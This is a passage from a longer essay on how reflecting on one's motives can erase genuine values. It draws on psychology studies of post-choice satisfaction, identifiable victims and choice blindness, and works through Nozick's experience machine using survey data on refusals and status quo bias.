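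## How reflection removes values people hold, and how to guard against it

The woman who plays the same recording of a string quartet every evening might one day ask herself why she likes it. She could say that the slow movement has a lovely tune, but also that the last movement is too long and the recording hisses. Whatever brings her back each night may be harder to put into words. If she judges the quartet only by what she managed to say, she will find more faults than merits, and she may decide to spend her evenings on something else.

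She might be right if playing the quartet was only a habit, but she might also have argued herself out of something she values. Reflecting on motives can lead people to make this mistake in several ways, and psychologists have tried to measure some of them.

### Motives that are hard to explain

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were paintings, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three were meant to be funny, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and was unexpectedly invited to take one home, which she chose with nobody watching.

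Twenty of the 21 women who hadn't given reasons took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About 25 days later, a researcher rang to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied, averaging −0.26 on a combined score centred on zero, while the others averaged +0.26.

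Wilson and colleagues think people can name the good points of a funny poster more easily than those of a Monet. On average, the women gave about two reasons for liking each funny poster and one for disliking it, but their reasons for and against the paintings were more evenly balanced. They then rated the posters almost exactly as their reasons implied. A few weeks later, they had probably forgotten those reasons and were looking at the poster the way they normally look at pictures. Satisfaction dropped most among women who had taken few art courses, perhaps because the others could better describe what they liked in a painting.

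One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Women who gave reasons and still chose a painting should have been as happy with it as women who chose one without giving reasons, but they averaged −0.10, against +0.23. Those who gave reasons and chose a funny poster were unhappier still, at −0.45, though the researchers reached only six of them. Giving reasons may have made women slightly less happy with whichever poster they chose, but the study is too small to tell.

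In an earlier paper, *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams and found that those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters. They found something similar when 243 students considered which courses to take. But a student who likes a jam the experts don't hasn't made a mistake, as Wilson and colleagues admit. The poster study is more relevant to values because it compares what each group later thought of its own choices.

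Someone could reply that the women's usual taste was only a habit. Perhaps they liked Monet because every student bedroom had one, and writing about the posters briefly freed them to enjoy a cat poster. To find out, we'd have to see which opinion lasts once they stop giving reasons. On average, the women who gave reasons seem to have later regretted their choices, which suggests that their new opinions didn't last. But if one of them still loved her cat poster at the end of the year, she'd have good reason to think she had discovered something about herself.

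The woman with the quartet should be suspicious if her conclusion surprises her and all her reasons are about things that are easy to name, such as the hiss. She can still think about the music. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which people who focused on their feelings, without trying to explain them, didn't change their attitudes in this way. They also think analysing reasons can help people weaken unwanted feelings, such as racial prejudice or a fear of public speaking.

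### Caring equally by caring less

The woman at the oil pond could become consistent by caring more about ducks in general or less about the one in front of her. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested which change people make. They paid 121 people on a university campus $5 each to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter from a charity. Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and described her poverty. Others gave statistics, including that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi.

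Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", who received over $700,000 from the public after she fell down a well in Texas. The table shows the average gifts.

| Letter | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people consistent, but almost entirely by reducing their gifts to Rokia. Across both letters, the average gift fell from $2.00 to $1.31.

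Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that people give too much to children like Rokia. In a second experiment, Small and colleagues told some people that others react more strongly to individuals, and the rest that others react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference. In a third, they gave no lesson, but gifts still fell from $2.38 to $1.43 when they printed the statistics alongside Rokia's story. In a fourth, people who had just done some arithmetic gave less to Rokia than people who had just described their feelings about words such as "baby". Neither exercise significantly affected gifts in response to the statistics.

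People who read the lesson didn't report feeling significantly less upset or sympathetic. But among those who read about Rokia, feelings were less closely correlated with donations in people who had read the lesson (0.34) than in people who hadn't (0.55). Those who had read the lesson may have felt as sorry for her as anyone else but decided that the feeling was a poor guide to how much to give.

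If so, they may have been right. Small and colleagues say that there is no correct amount to give, so they can't claim that the lesson made anyone give too little. Dai's "shut up and divide" would imply that the extra $1.47 for Rokia was a mistake. We could learn more by asking people what they did with the $1.47. If they sent it to a charity that helps more children, they kept their concern and redirected it. If they spent it on themselves and would be embarrassed to have this pointed out, they probably gave up something they valued for the sake of a tidy principle.

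The evidence for this effect has since weakened. *The identifiable victim effect*, a review that combined 41 studies, found that people do give more to identified victims, but the average correlation was only 0.05, which means that identification accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people helped. The effect was reliable mainly in certain conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a poor child, so Rokia's story should have been a favourable case. But *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated the research by Small and colleagues and found no support for the effect. The estimated effect was zero to three decimal places, and the upper end of the range was only 0.3 per cent of the variation.

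If people don't favour the identified child to begin with, a lesson about that bias can't correct it. So we can't rely on the original experiment to show that reflection usually makes people less generous. Reflection may sometimes make them more generous. Small and colleagues describe a study in which people decided whether AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. Distracted liberals offered less to patients they blamed for their illness, while liberals who could concentrate treated all the patients alike.

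Levelling down remains an easy mistake to make in private, because someone who notices that they care more about one thing than another can always remove the difference by caring less about the first. The warning sign is that one concern has shrunk and no other has grown. For example, a man who decides that he grieves too much for his dog, given how little he feels about famines, should check whether he has started doing anything about famines.

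### Defending answers they never gave

By several standards, a motive is a value if the person endorses it after thinking about it. This assumes that people's endorsements express attitudes they already have, but psychological research on choice blindness gives some reason to doubt that.

In the first of these experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, so participants saw the face they had rejected. They reported only 13 per cent of the swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. When they didn't report a swap, they usually gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

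Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. Participants filled in a paper survey about general principles and issues then in the news. The researchers used a conjuring trick to reverse two of each person's answers, then asked them to discuss what they had written. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

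Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tried this during a Swedish general election in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. They altered people's answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions to fit the opposite side. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes. *Depolarizing American voters* describes experiments in the United States in which researchers altered answers so that people seemed more open to both candidates. Participants corrected 12 per cent of the altered answers in one experiment and 41 per cent in another, so how often people notice must depend a good deal on the set-up.

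Suppose a man does this to himself by accident. He keeps notes on his motives, and one tired evening he writes that he no longer cares about his allotment. In the spring he finds the note, having forgotten his mood that evening, and thinks of several good reasons why he doesn't care. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that people work out their opinions partly from the answers they think they gave, which could explain how this happens. The man would sincerely endorse giving up the allotment, but only because of a mistake in his notes.

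The experiments don't show that people have no opinions of their own. In an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people were less confident in the altered answers even when they didn't notice the change, and the alterations didn't affect how they intended to vote. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues from pupil measurements that people sometimes detect a swap without reporting it. Some participants may also have noticed something wrong but been too polite to accuse the experimenter of cheating.

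It seems fair to conclude that an opinion wasn't a value if the person had hardly considered the question before and doesn't notice when their answer is changed. We'd expect a father to notice if his answers were changed to say that he didn't mind what happened to his daughter. For opinions between these extremes, we could explain the trick and see which answer the person goes back to, or wait until acting on the opinion takes effort or sacrifice. If the man with the allotment gets up early to cover his seedlings when there's a frost, his behaviour is better evidence of what he values than his reasons for giving the allotment up.

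He could also try arguing the other side before he relies on his reasons. If he can explain just as fluently and sincerely why the allotment matters to him, he learns very little from being able to explain why it doesn't.

### Huck's conscience

People can also lose a good motive by judging it against bad principles. If Huckleberry Finn had acted on his principles, he would have turned Jim in instead of lying to protect him.

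In a 1974 essay, *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett treats this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck has no argument for protecting Jim, but he can't bring himself to betray his friend. Afterwards he concludes that doing right is too much trouble and that he'll do whatever comes handiest. Bennett compares him with Heinrich Himmler, who praised SS officers for carrying out mass murder and, as he saw it, remaining decent men. On Bennett's reading, Himmler also had some sympathy but overcame it for his principles.

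Bennett thinks that people should check their principles against their sympathies, and should keep those sympathies alive so that they can. Someone who trains himself out of every feeling his principles can't justify will have no way to notice if the principles are monstrous. But Bennett doesn't conclude that feelings should always win. A mother who can't bear to hear her baby cry should still let the nurse give the injection.

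Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*. Over weeks on a raft with Jim, Huck has heard about Jim's hopes and fears and has come to see him as a person much like himself. Huck couldn't put this into words, and he'd deny that it gave him a reason to help. But on Arpaly's view, he is responding to what makes it wrong to turn Jim in, so he acts well and for a good reason without knowing it.

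If Bennett is right, Huck's sympathy is a useful check on his principles but not a judgement about what Jim is owed. If Arpaly is right, the sympathy already contains the better judgement, and Huck's conscious reasoning has gone wrong. We could choose between the two readings by asking what would change his feeling. If he would have lied just as readily for any man who looked sad, he was merely soft-hearted. If his loyalty depends on what he has learned about Jim, and would weaken if Jim turned out to be cruel, Arpaly's reading seems better.

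When a principle requires someone to hurt a particular person, and their resistance grows as they get to know that person, they should examine the principle before they try to get rid of the feeling. A defender of Huck's conscience could reply that his resistance was weakness rather than a value. People are right to overrule some sympathies, such as a juror's fondness for a charming fraudster. But the juror could explain a guilty verdict to the people he robbed, and she'd feel more confident in it after meeting them, whereas Huck would find it very hard to explain to Jim why he should be sent back.

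### Swapping a value for its measure

A man who wants to be healthier and see more of the countryside buys a watch that counts his steps. A year later he is pacing round his kitchen at eleven at night to reach 10,000 steps. He has given up swimming, which the watch doesn't count.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. Someone starts with values that are rich or hard to define, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to be guided by the simplified version instead. Nguyen's other examples include likes on social media, students' grades and academics' citation counts. Organisations need measures that they can easily collect and compare, so their measures tend to leave out whatever is peculiar to one person's life. Nguyen worries that people who adopt such measures stop adjusting their values to suit themselves.

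Anyone who tries to write down a utility function is tempted to replace a value with something easier to count. A woman who values her friends might count the evenings she spends with them each month. Three dull dinners would then score 3, and staying on the phone until two in the morning with a friend whose father has just died would score nothing. She'll correct the number if she remembers that it only stands for friendship, but if she forgets, she'll begin to resent the phone calls.

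The man with the watch can reasonably reply that he never saw much of the countryside before, and that the count on his watch got him off the sofa when wanting to be healthier never had. Perhaps the rich value was only a pleasant idea he had about himself. Or he may have valued walking before and value the count now, in which case he has changed his mind and his value has not been captured.

Suppose a man has given up swimming to reach 10,000 steps a day on his watch. We could test what he values by offering to strap the watch to his dog, so that he would reach the target without walking. If the offer doesn't interest him, he still wants something that the steps stand for, and he should go back to swimming. If he's tempted, he now wants the number itself, and he can ask himself whether he would recommend this hobby to a friend. People often pursue measures they would never recommend, which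 makes it hard to believe they have just changed their minds about what they value. But he might truthfully say that he enjoys trying to hit a target, and then that enjoyment counts as a separate motive alongside his health.

### Taking out one motive and leaving the rest

Other things can depend on a motive even if it isn't a value, so removing it can do harm. Dai saw this danger in removing some kinds of boredom and leaving others. He also said that people's bad feelings about their own feelings were never meant to guide changes to the mind.

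Suppose a woman spends each evening playing the piano, seeing friends or reading. These give her 10, 9 and 8 units of enjoyment, but boredom halves the figure for anything she did on either of the previous two evenings. On Monday she plays the piano. On Tuesday the piano is worth only 5, so she sees her friends, and on Wednesday she reads. By Thursday the piano is worth 10 again, and she repeats the cycle. She averages 9 units an evening.

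She thinks it's a pity to tire of the piano, so she finds a way to stop getting bored of it. The piano is now worth 10 every evening, so she never does anything else. Her average has gone up from 9 to 10, and if she checks how much she's enjoying herself, she'll conclude that the change was a success, even though she no longer sees her friends.

She may well be right that she didn't value boredom and doesn't miss it. Her mistake, if she made one, was to treat it as unconnected to her other motives. She could find out by arranging to see her friends every Tuesday. If she's glad she went, she valued them all along and had been relying on boredom to get her out of the house. She can then do without the boredom as long as she keeps making the arrangement. If every Tuesday feels like an interruption, she may have been using her friends as a rest from the piano. That would be sad to discover, but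 it wouldn't mean that reflection had removed something she valued.

A man who feels guilty whenever he forgets to ring his mother might sensibly want to be rid of the guilt. But the guilt may be what keeps him ringing her, so he should probably make the calls a habit before he tries to get rid of it.

### Keeping the losses small

The smoker and the snob would also be making a mistake if they refused to reflect, because they would keep motives they'd be better off without. People can instead reflect in ways that make a mistake less likely or easier to undo, though each precaution has a drawback.

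Like the bell-ringer who considered going every other week instead of stopping, people can generally give a motive lower priority without giving it up. This protects against nearly every failure described above, because someone who still acts on a motive occasionally can discover its worth later. But the lower motive needs its own share of time. If a novelist always puts writing ahead of reading funny websites, and could always write for another hour, she'll never open a website again. If she has 35 free hours a week and sets aside four for things she ranks low, she loses about 11 per cent of her writing time. For some motives the share should be zero. The woman who despised certain accents, for example, has no reason to keep any of her contempt.

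Some of those hours should go to things a person enjoys without approving of them. The commenter who wanted to keep both his novel and his websites thought a future in which people did only what they approved of would be dull and puritanical, though he also thought it would be pointless to do only what they liked. He remembered sometimes deciding, on reflection, that the approving part of his mind was "a huge prude". His view is a helpful corrective for anyone who sides with endorsed motives by default. It would have let the women keep their Monets, since enjoying a picture doesn't require a defence of it. The problem is that the same reasoning could protect cravings, such as those of a smoker who enjoys cigarettes without approving of them. He can reserve the time for pleasures he'd be sorry to lose, which rules out anything he would happily press a button to stop wanting.

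It's safer to change what one does than what one wants, and safer to make a change that one can undo. As discussed earlier, the value of a trial year depends heavily on whether the bell-ringer would notice a mistake. The poster study suggests that a trial should also be long enough for people to forget their reasons, because the women seemed happy with their choices at the time. But some things don't survive a pause: a friend may stop calling, and a language learned at school may be gone after ten years. Other things are available only to people who rule out going back. A husband who reviews his marriage every March, ready to leave if it seems to be going badly, lacks what a sincere promise to stay would have given him.

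People can also leave some of their preferences incomplete. Suppose a couple can't decide between staying in their cottage and moving to a city flat. They take two utility functions seriously, and they rank one home above another only if it scores higher on both.

| Home | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 10 | 8 |
| Cottage needing £5,000 of repairs | 9 | 7 |
| City flat | 8 | 10 |

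The undamaged cottage is better than the damaged one on both functions. The flat is better than each cottage on one function and worse on the other, so the couple don't rank it against either. Leaving the question open keeps them from inventing an answer and then adjusting their other values to fit it.

The drawback is that they can make a series of reasonable choices and end up worse off. They could swap the cottage for the flat, because they don't prefer the cottage, and later swap the flat for the damaged cottage, because they don't prefer the flat. They would then have the cottage they started with and a £5,000 bill. They can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already given up. But they have to remember what they gave up, and they will turn down a damaged cottage that a couple with the same tastes who never gave up the undamaged one could reasonably accept.

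Ann and Ben ended up with different values because their reflections began differently, so it makes sense for one person to reflect more than once, from different starting points. Ben, who worked upwards from his weakest motive, could start again from his friendships and ask what sort of principle would let him keep them. If he gets the same answer both ways, he can be more confident in it.

The starting points need to differ in kind. Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which people analysed their reasons on four separate occasions, and their attitudes changed about as much as if they had done it once. Listing reasons four times may just repeat the same bias in favour of what's easy to say. The woman with the quartet would learn more from listing her reasons one week, listening without comment the next, and asking a friend who loves the piece to describe it the week after. If she gets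 three different answers, she should treat the question as unsettled and keep listening.

Finally, people can later ask whether they miss anything they gave up. They'll do this better if they write down at the start what they care about and what they'd expect to feel if dropping it was a mistake. The choice blindness experiments suggest that people may misremember their old opinions, so the list should be in their own handwriting, and it would be wise to leave a copy with someone else.

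The choice of questions also matters. If we ask the pianist whether she misses her friends, she may feel she ought to say yes. The researchers who rang the women about their posters asked how much they liked them, but also whether the poster was on the wall. People can ask themselves similar questions about a motive they have dropped, such as whether they've kept the equipment, whether they still slow down when they pass the place, and what they would pay to have it back. People who have stopped caring about something may not notice the change, so they could put the same questions to a friend who knew them before.

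## A worked case: wanting a real life and not a simulated one

When the pianist stopped tiring of the piano, she enjoyed her evenings more and lost touch with her friends. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a more extreme exchange. Neuropsychologists offer to float a person in a tank and stimulate their brain to give them the experience of writing a great novel, making a friend or doing anything else they like. The person picks two years of experiences from a library, then comes out briefly to pick the next two. In the tank, they believe it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. In Nozick's 1989 version, people go in for life and don't remember choosing to.

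Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and most do. Weijers reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that 66 of 79 first-year students (84 per cent) preferred reality when they considered the 1974 version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 71 per cent refused in a shorter version used by the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven.

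Philosophers have mostly used people's refusal of a simulated life against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, objects that this argument assumes that people's preferences settle what is good for them. The objection matters much less here, because we only want to know whether these people value a real life or are just attached to the life they have.

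### What the refusal passes easily

Suppose Ruth refuses the machine. She meets the dispositional standard for valuing a real life if she would turn the machine down in practice. She meets Frankfurt's standard if she's glad to be moved by this wish, and Watson's if she thinks a life in touch with the world is a better one. Nozick thought it was, and held that we desire this connection because it is important, whether or not we desire it. Heathwood's standard is harder to meet, because Ruth may be repelled by the tank and the electrodes without feeling any attraction to reality.

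The button test helps with that doubt. Ruth would happily press a button that removed her horror of tanks, but not one that removed her wish for a real life, because she would then climb into the machine and lose that life. She would also be upset to hear that someone was going to carry her into the machine while she slept, even though she would not know afterwards that it had happened. Her wish is therefore more like the boy's ambition to be an astronaut than like the dieter's urge to eat a biscuit.

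But a woman who wanted only to keep her present life, real or not, could give all the same answers. So the standards and the buttons show that Ruth has an aim and not just a reflex, but they don't show what that aim is.

We can learn a little more from her other choices. Nozick asks whether we would wish our children a life of great satisfaction in which critics only pretended to admire their work, their partners had secret affairs, and their own children detested them. If Ruth wouldn't, her refusal of a simulated life fits with what she wants for other people. She could also ask whether she'd want to know if her colleagues laughed at her singing. If she'd rather not, she may still value contact with reality, but she doesn't want as much of it as she can get.

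Hindriks and Douven compared the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences. They found that 29 per cent of people accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. This gap need not mean that many people were refusing the machinery, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. Ruth could take it and go on living among real people, so she can accept the pill and refuse the machine without contradicting herself.

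### What might have caused it

Weijers asked his students to explain their answers. About a third of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned responsibilities to their families, and 9 per cent thought it would be depressing to come out every two years, which is a worry about pleasure. He classed another 10 per cent as having overactive imaginations, including some who found the machine unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this last judgement unfair, since one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out of the machine was that its world is artificial.

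Matthew Silverstein has argued that people's desires, including the desire not to plug in, all come from the pursuit of pleasure. Even if Ruth's wish arose that way, she refuses the machine while expecting to enjoy her life less. We can't infer from the origin of her wish that pleasure is what she wants now.

Status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, is a more serious rival explanation. Weijers (2013) describes some of the evidence for it in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*. In one experiment, students who filled in a survey received either a mug or a chocolate bar, and could then swap it for the other at no cost. Because the items were handed out at random, about half the students should have received the one they liked less, whichever item was more popular, but only about 10 per cent swapped.

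In another study, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some already had an expensive, reliable supply and others a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the combination they had, and only 6 per cent wanted the other group's. They may have had good reasons to keep what they had, such as having already bought candles, so the mug study is better evidence.

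Ruth might prefer her real life only because it is the one she already has, just as people value a mug more once they own it. To find out, we have to ask which life she would choose if she had started in the simulated one.

### Starting inside the machine

Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student, asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy whether they would leave a simulated life. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger comes to the participant's door and apologises for a mistake. The participant's brain has been in an experience machine, and their whole life so far has been a computer program. Participants were asked whether they would like to be unplugged.

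Different groups heard different things about the life waiting for them outside.

| Real life outside the machine | Left (%) | Stayed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 54 | 46 |
| Prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13 | 87 |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50 | 50 |
| Not at all like their life so far | 41 | 59 |

The prison version has the most striking result but is the least informative, because Nozick had already set aside comparisons with extremely dire lives, and someone can value reality a great deal and still not want to spend their life in a cell. The Monaco version is more informative. A participant who cared only about pleasure or only about reality would presumably leave, yet half of the participants stayed, so something else must have kept them there.

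We can roughly estimate how many of the refusals came from people who would have stayed wherever they started. Suppose some people always choose reality, some always choose the machine, and the rest stay where they are. When people start outside, 84 per cent refuse the machine, which includes both those who always choose reality and those who stay put. When people start inside and know nothing about the life outside, 54 per cent leave, and these are only the people who always choose reality. That leaves 30 per cent who stay put and 16 per cent who always choose the machine. On these figures, people who stay put account for about a third of the original refusals. If we use the fourth version, in which 41 per cent left, they account for about half.

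These figures are uncertain because De Brigard had only about 24 students in each group. The difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student, and a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 31 to 69. The estimate also rests on the assumption that everyone who stays is attached to what they know, but some might refuse to enter because they distrust the machine. Basil Smith later tested something close to the fourth version on a more varied group from two countries, and 71 per cent stayed. Weijers thinks most of the increase may be due to Smith's wording, which put more emphasis on having to start life again.

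De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, returns to the argument and adds that people may be avoiding risk. That could explain some of the answers about Monaco, since a student who has never painted can't be sure of enjoying life as an artist. He also points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But his results don't support a claim as strong as the title, because more than half of the students who knew nothing about the life outside chose to leave for it, with no promise that it would be better.

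### Deciding for Boris

De Brigard's students would lose a familiar life by leaving the machine, as Nozick's readers would by entering it. Weijers tried to remove the advantage of familiarity from both options. He asked students to advise a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other permanently, and he won't remember choosing.

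This time about 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's version. Weijers used intermediate versions to find out which changes mattered, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports the results. Removing distractions from the story raised acceptance by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. An earlier pair of surveys with slightly different wording also found that dividing the past made a 12-point difference. The starting point therefore seems to matter, but much less than we would guess from comparing Nozick's version with De Brigard's prison.

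Some of the students who sent Boris into the machine may also value reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the machine would make Boris far happier, so these students might have thought that reality was worth something, but less than the extra happiness. Rowland gave 81 people a version in which both lives were equally enjoyable, and 73 of them chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

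The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland's reply seems adequate. He had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 indicated that it made no difference. The bigger limitation is that people who cared only slightly about reality would also choose it if they gave up nothing by doing so. So Rowland's result is good evidence that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, and Weijers's suggests that about half of people give it less weight than a large gain in enjoyment.

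Some people refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Guido Löhr notes in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that other researchers have treated this sort of finding as a sign of bias. Ruth would be inconsistent if she gave that advice while thinking reality was good for everyone. But if she thinks it is only one of her own values, she can send a pleasure-loving stranger into the machine for the same reason she'd give an opera ticket to someone who likes opera. She can't settle the matter by deferring to experts either, because Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the thought experiment, and about as likely to ignore parts of the story.

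### The reversal test and the wrong child

These experiments all resemble Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, in which the bell-ringer had to explain why she didn't want either fewer or more evenings of ringing.

Ruth can't easily apply the test because, as far as she knows, her life is already real. Weijers therefore reverses the starting point. In his story, a philosopher at a conference learns that she has been living in a machine, and takes a blue pill to visit reality. Reality is a little duller than what she's used to. Most of her friends and family are in machines of their own or don't exist, and her father isn't really the man she knew as Dad. She can stay, or take a red pill that returns her to the machine and erases her memory of the visit. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine in this version than in Nozick's.

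If Ruth would take the red pill, she opposes moving in either direction and fails the test. But a mother might refuse to exchange her son for a slightly cleverer and kinder boy, and if she'd had the other boy, she wouldn't have exchanged him for her son. She opposes both changes, though she doesn't think her son is the best of all possible children. Hardly anyone would call her love a bias. She loves this particular boy, as Cohen thought we may value a thing as the particular thing it is. The student with the mug chooses in the same way, but would probably feel a bit silly when someone pointed it out.

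So the reversal test can show that someone is attached to what they already have, but not whether the attachment is a mistake. Weijers (2019) reports in *There's No Place Like Home* that Smith thought it often wasn't a mistake in De Brigard's study, because people were rationally holding on to things of value, such as their relationships and the places they knew.

Weijers tested the part about relationships. He asked 140 Americans about a machine that would give them a much more enjoyable life among simulated people, and 58 per cent refused. He told another 101 that all their friends and family had already gone into their own machines and would be out of reach whatever they decided. Only 32 per cent of this group refused. He concludes that people care less about reality than about continuing their relationships.

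Another possible reading of this result is that the first group wanted reality mainly for the real people in it. The second group had already lost their real relationships, so by refusing they could keep only a world without the people they loved. Some of them may also have taken their families' decisions as a sign that the machine was a good idea. To choose between these readings, we could offer people a machine that simulated their friends while the real friends stayed outside and could still visit each other. Ruth might accept a copy of her sister if her sister were gone for good, but be horrified at exchanging her sister for a copy.

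Ruth's attachment to the people inside a machine also depends on what she thinks they are. If they are conscious, going back could be a way to keep real friends. If they aren't, she may be like the man who loves a robot puppy because he thinks it has feelings.

### What an informed Ruth would want

Asking what Ruth would want with full information adds very little. From the inside, a machine life feels just like a real one, so if she vividly imagined both, she would notice only that the machine life was more fun. If we remind her that her friends in the machine are simulated, she'll care only if she already cared whether her friends were real.

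Information about the machine itself may be more useful. In the 2018 surveys, Weijers told people that they had tried it before, had enjoyed it and hadn't noticed anything odd. Of these people, 58 per cent refused, compared with 84 per cent for Nozick's version, although the two groups also differed in other ways. An informed Ruth might be less afraid of the machine, but most people given this information still refused.

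To write her wish as part of a utility function, we need more than a list of her experiences, because two lives can contain identical experiences and differ in whether they are real. Suppose that she adds up three things:

U = enjoyment + r (if the life is real) + k (if it is the life she already has).

Let r be 6 and k be 3, and suppose the machine offers 5 more units of enjoyment. If Ruth starts outside, staying there is worth 9 and entering is worth 5, so she refuses. If she starts inside, leaving is worth 6 and staying is worth 8, so she stays. She has been consistent throughout. If k were 0, she would choose reality from either starting point.

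The experiments give evidence about different parts of this formula. Rowland made the two lives equally enjoyable and gave neither an advantage as the starting point, so his participants needed only an r above zero to choose reality. For De Brigard's students who turned down Monaco, k must have been larger than r plus the pleasures of wealth, unless they were avoiding a risk or doubted that they would enjoy being rich.

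Ruth then has to say what r is for. Nozick suggests that people want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something deeper than a man-made world. He also imagines a "result machine", which would produce whatever effects on the world a person would have produced themselves. If that would satisfy Ruth, she cares about making a difference and can drop the term for contact. Nozick also thinks a machine that everyone shared might be less objectionable. If Ruth would go in as long as her friends came too, most of her r is for them.

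### How much of the refusal is about reality

Weijers's versions give a rough way to divide up the refusals. Out of every 100 students, 84 refused Nozick's machine. That number fell by about 16 when he removed distractions, by another 12 when students advised a stranger, and by another 12 when the stranger had no single familiar life to keep. About 45 still refused, even though the machine offered much more enjoyment.

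So around half of the refusals seem to come from valuing reality. Attachment to the familiar accounts for about a seventh if we count only the effect of the starting point, or nearly three tenths if asking people to advise a stranger changes their answers mainly by making them forget their own lives. The rest seem to come from distrust of the machine and other distractions. The earlier calculation from De Brigard's figures gave more weight to familiarity, but it couldn't separate attachment from distrust.

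We shouldn't rely heavily on these fractions. Each student answered only one version, so the fractions show how many people gave each answer, not how much of each motive any one person has. Weijers might also have got different figures if he had made the changes in another order. And if the later survey findings about friends and family are correct, much of the apparent love of reality is love of particular people who happen to be real.

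This division depends almost entirely on switching the starting point and varying the enjoyment. Without those experiments, Ruth could have passed the other tests and still not known whether she cared about reality or only about her own life. She can now be fairly confident that r is above zero but knows much less about its size. If the machine is permanent, her doubt is a reason to stay out, because once inside she would never notice that she had made a mistake.

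A larger version of De Brigard's study could change the estimate. Researchers could tell people that they are in a machine, that their friends are real people connected to the same one, and that they can all leave together for lives they'll enjoy just as much. If half the participants still chose to stay, familiarity would deserve a much larger share than a quarter. If nearly everyone left, Smith would probably be right that De Brigard's students were holding on to their relationships. The researchers could then make the life outside gradually less enjoyable and see when people stopped leaving, to get a better idea of how much reality is worth to them.
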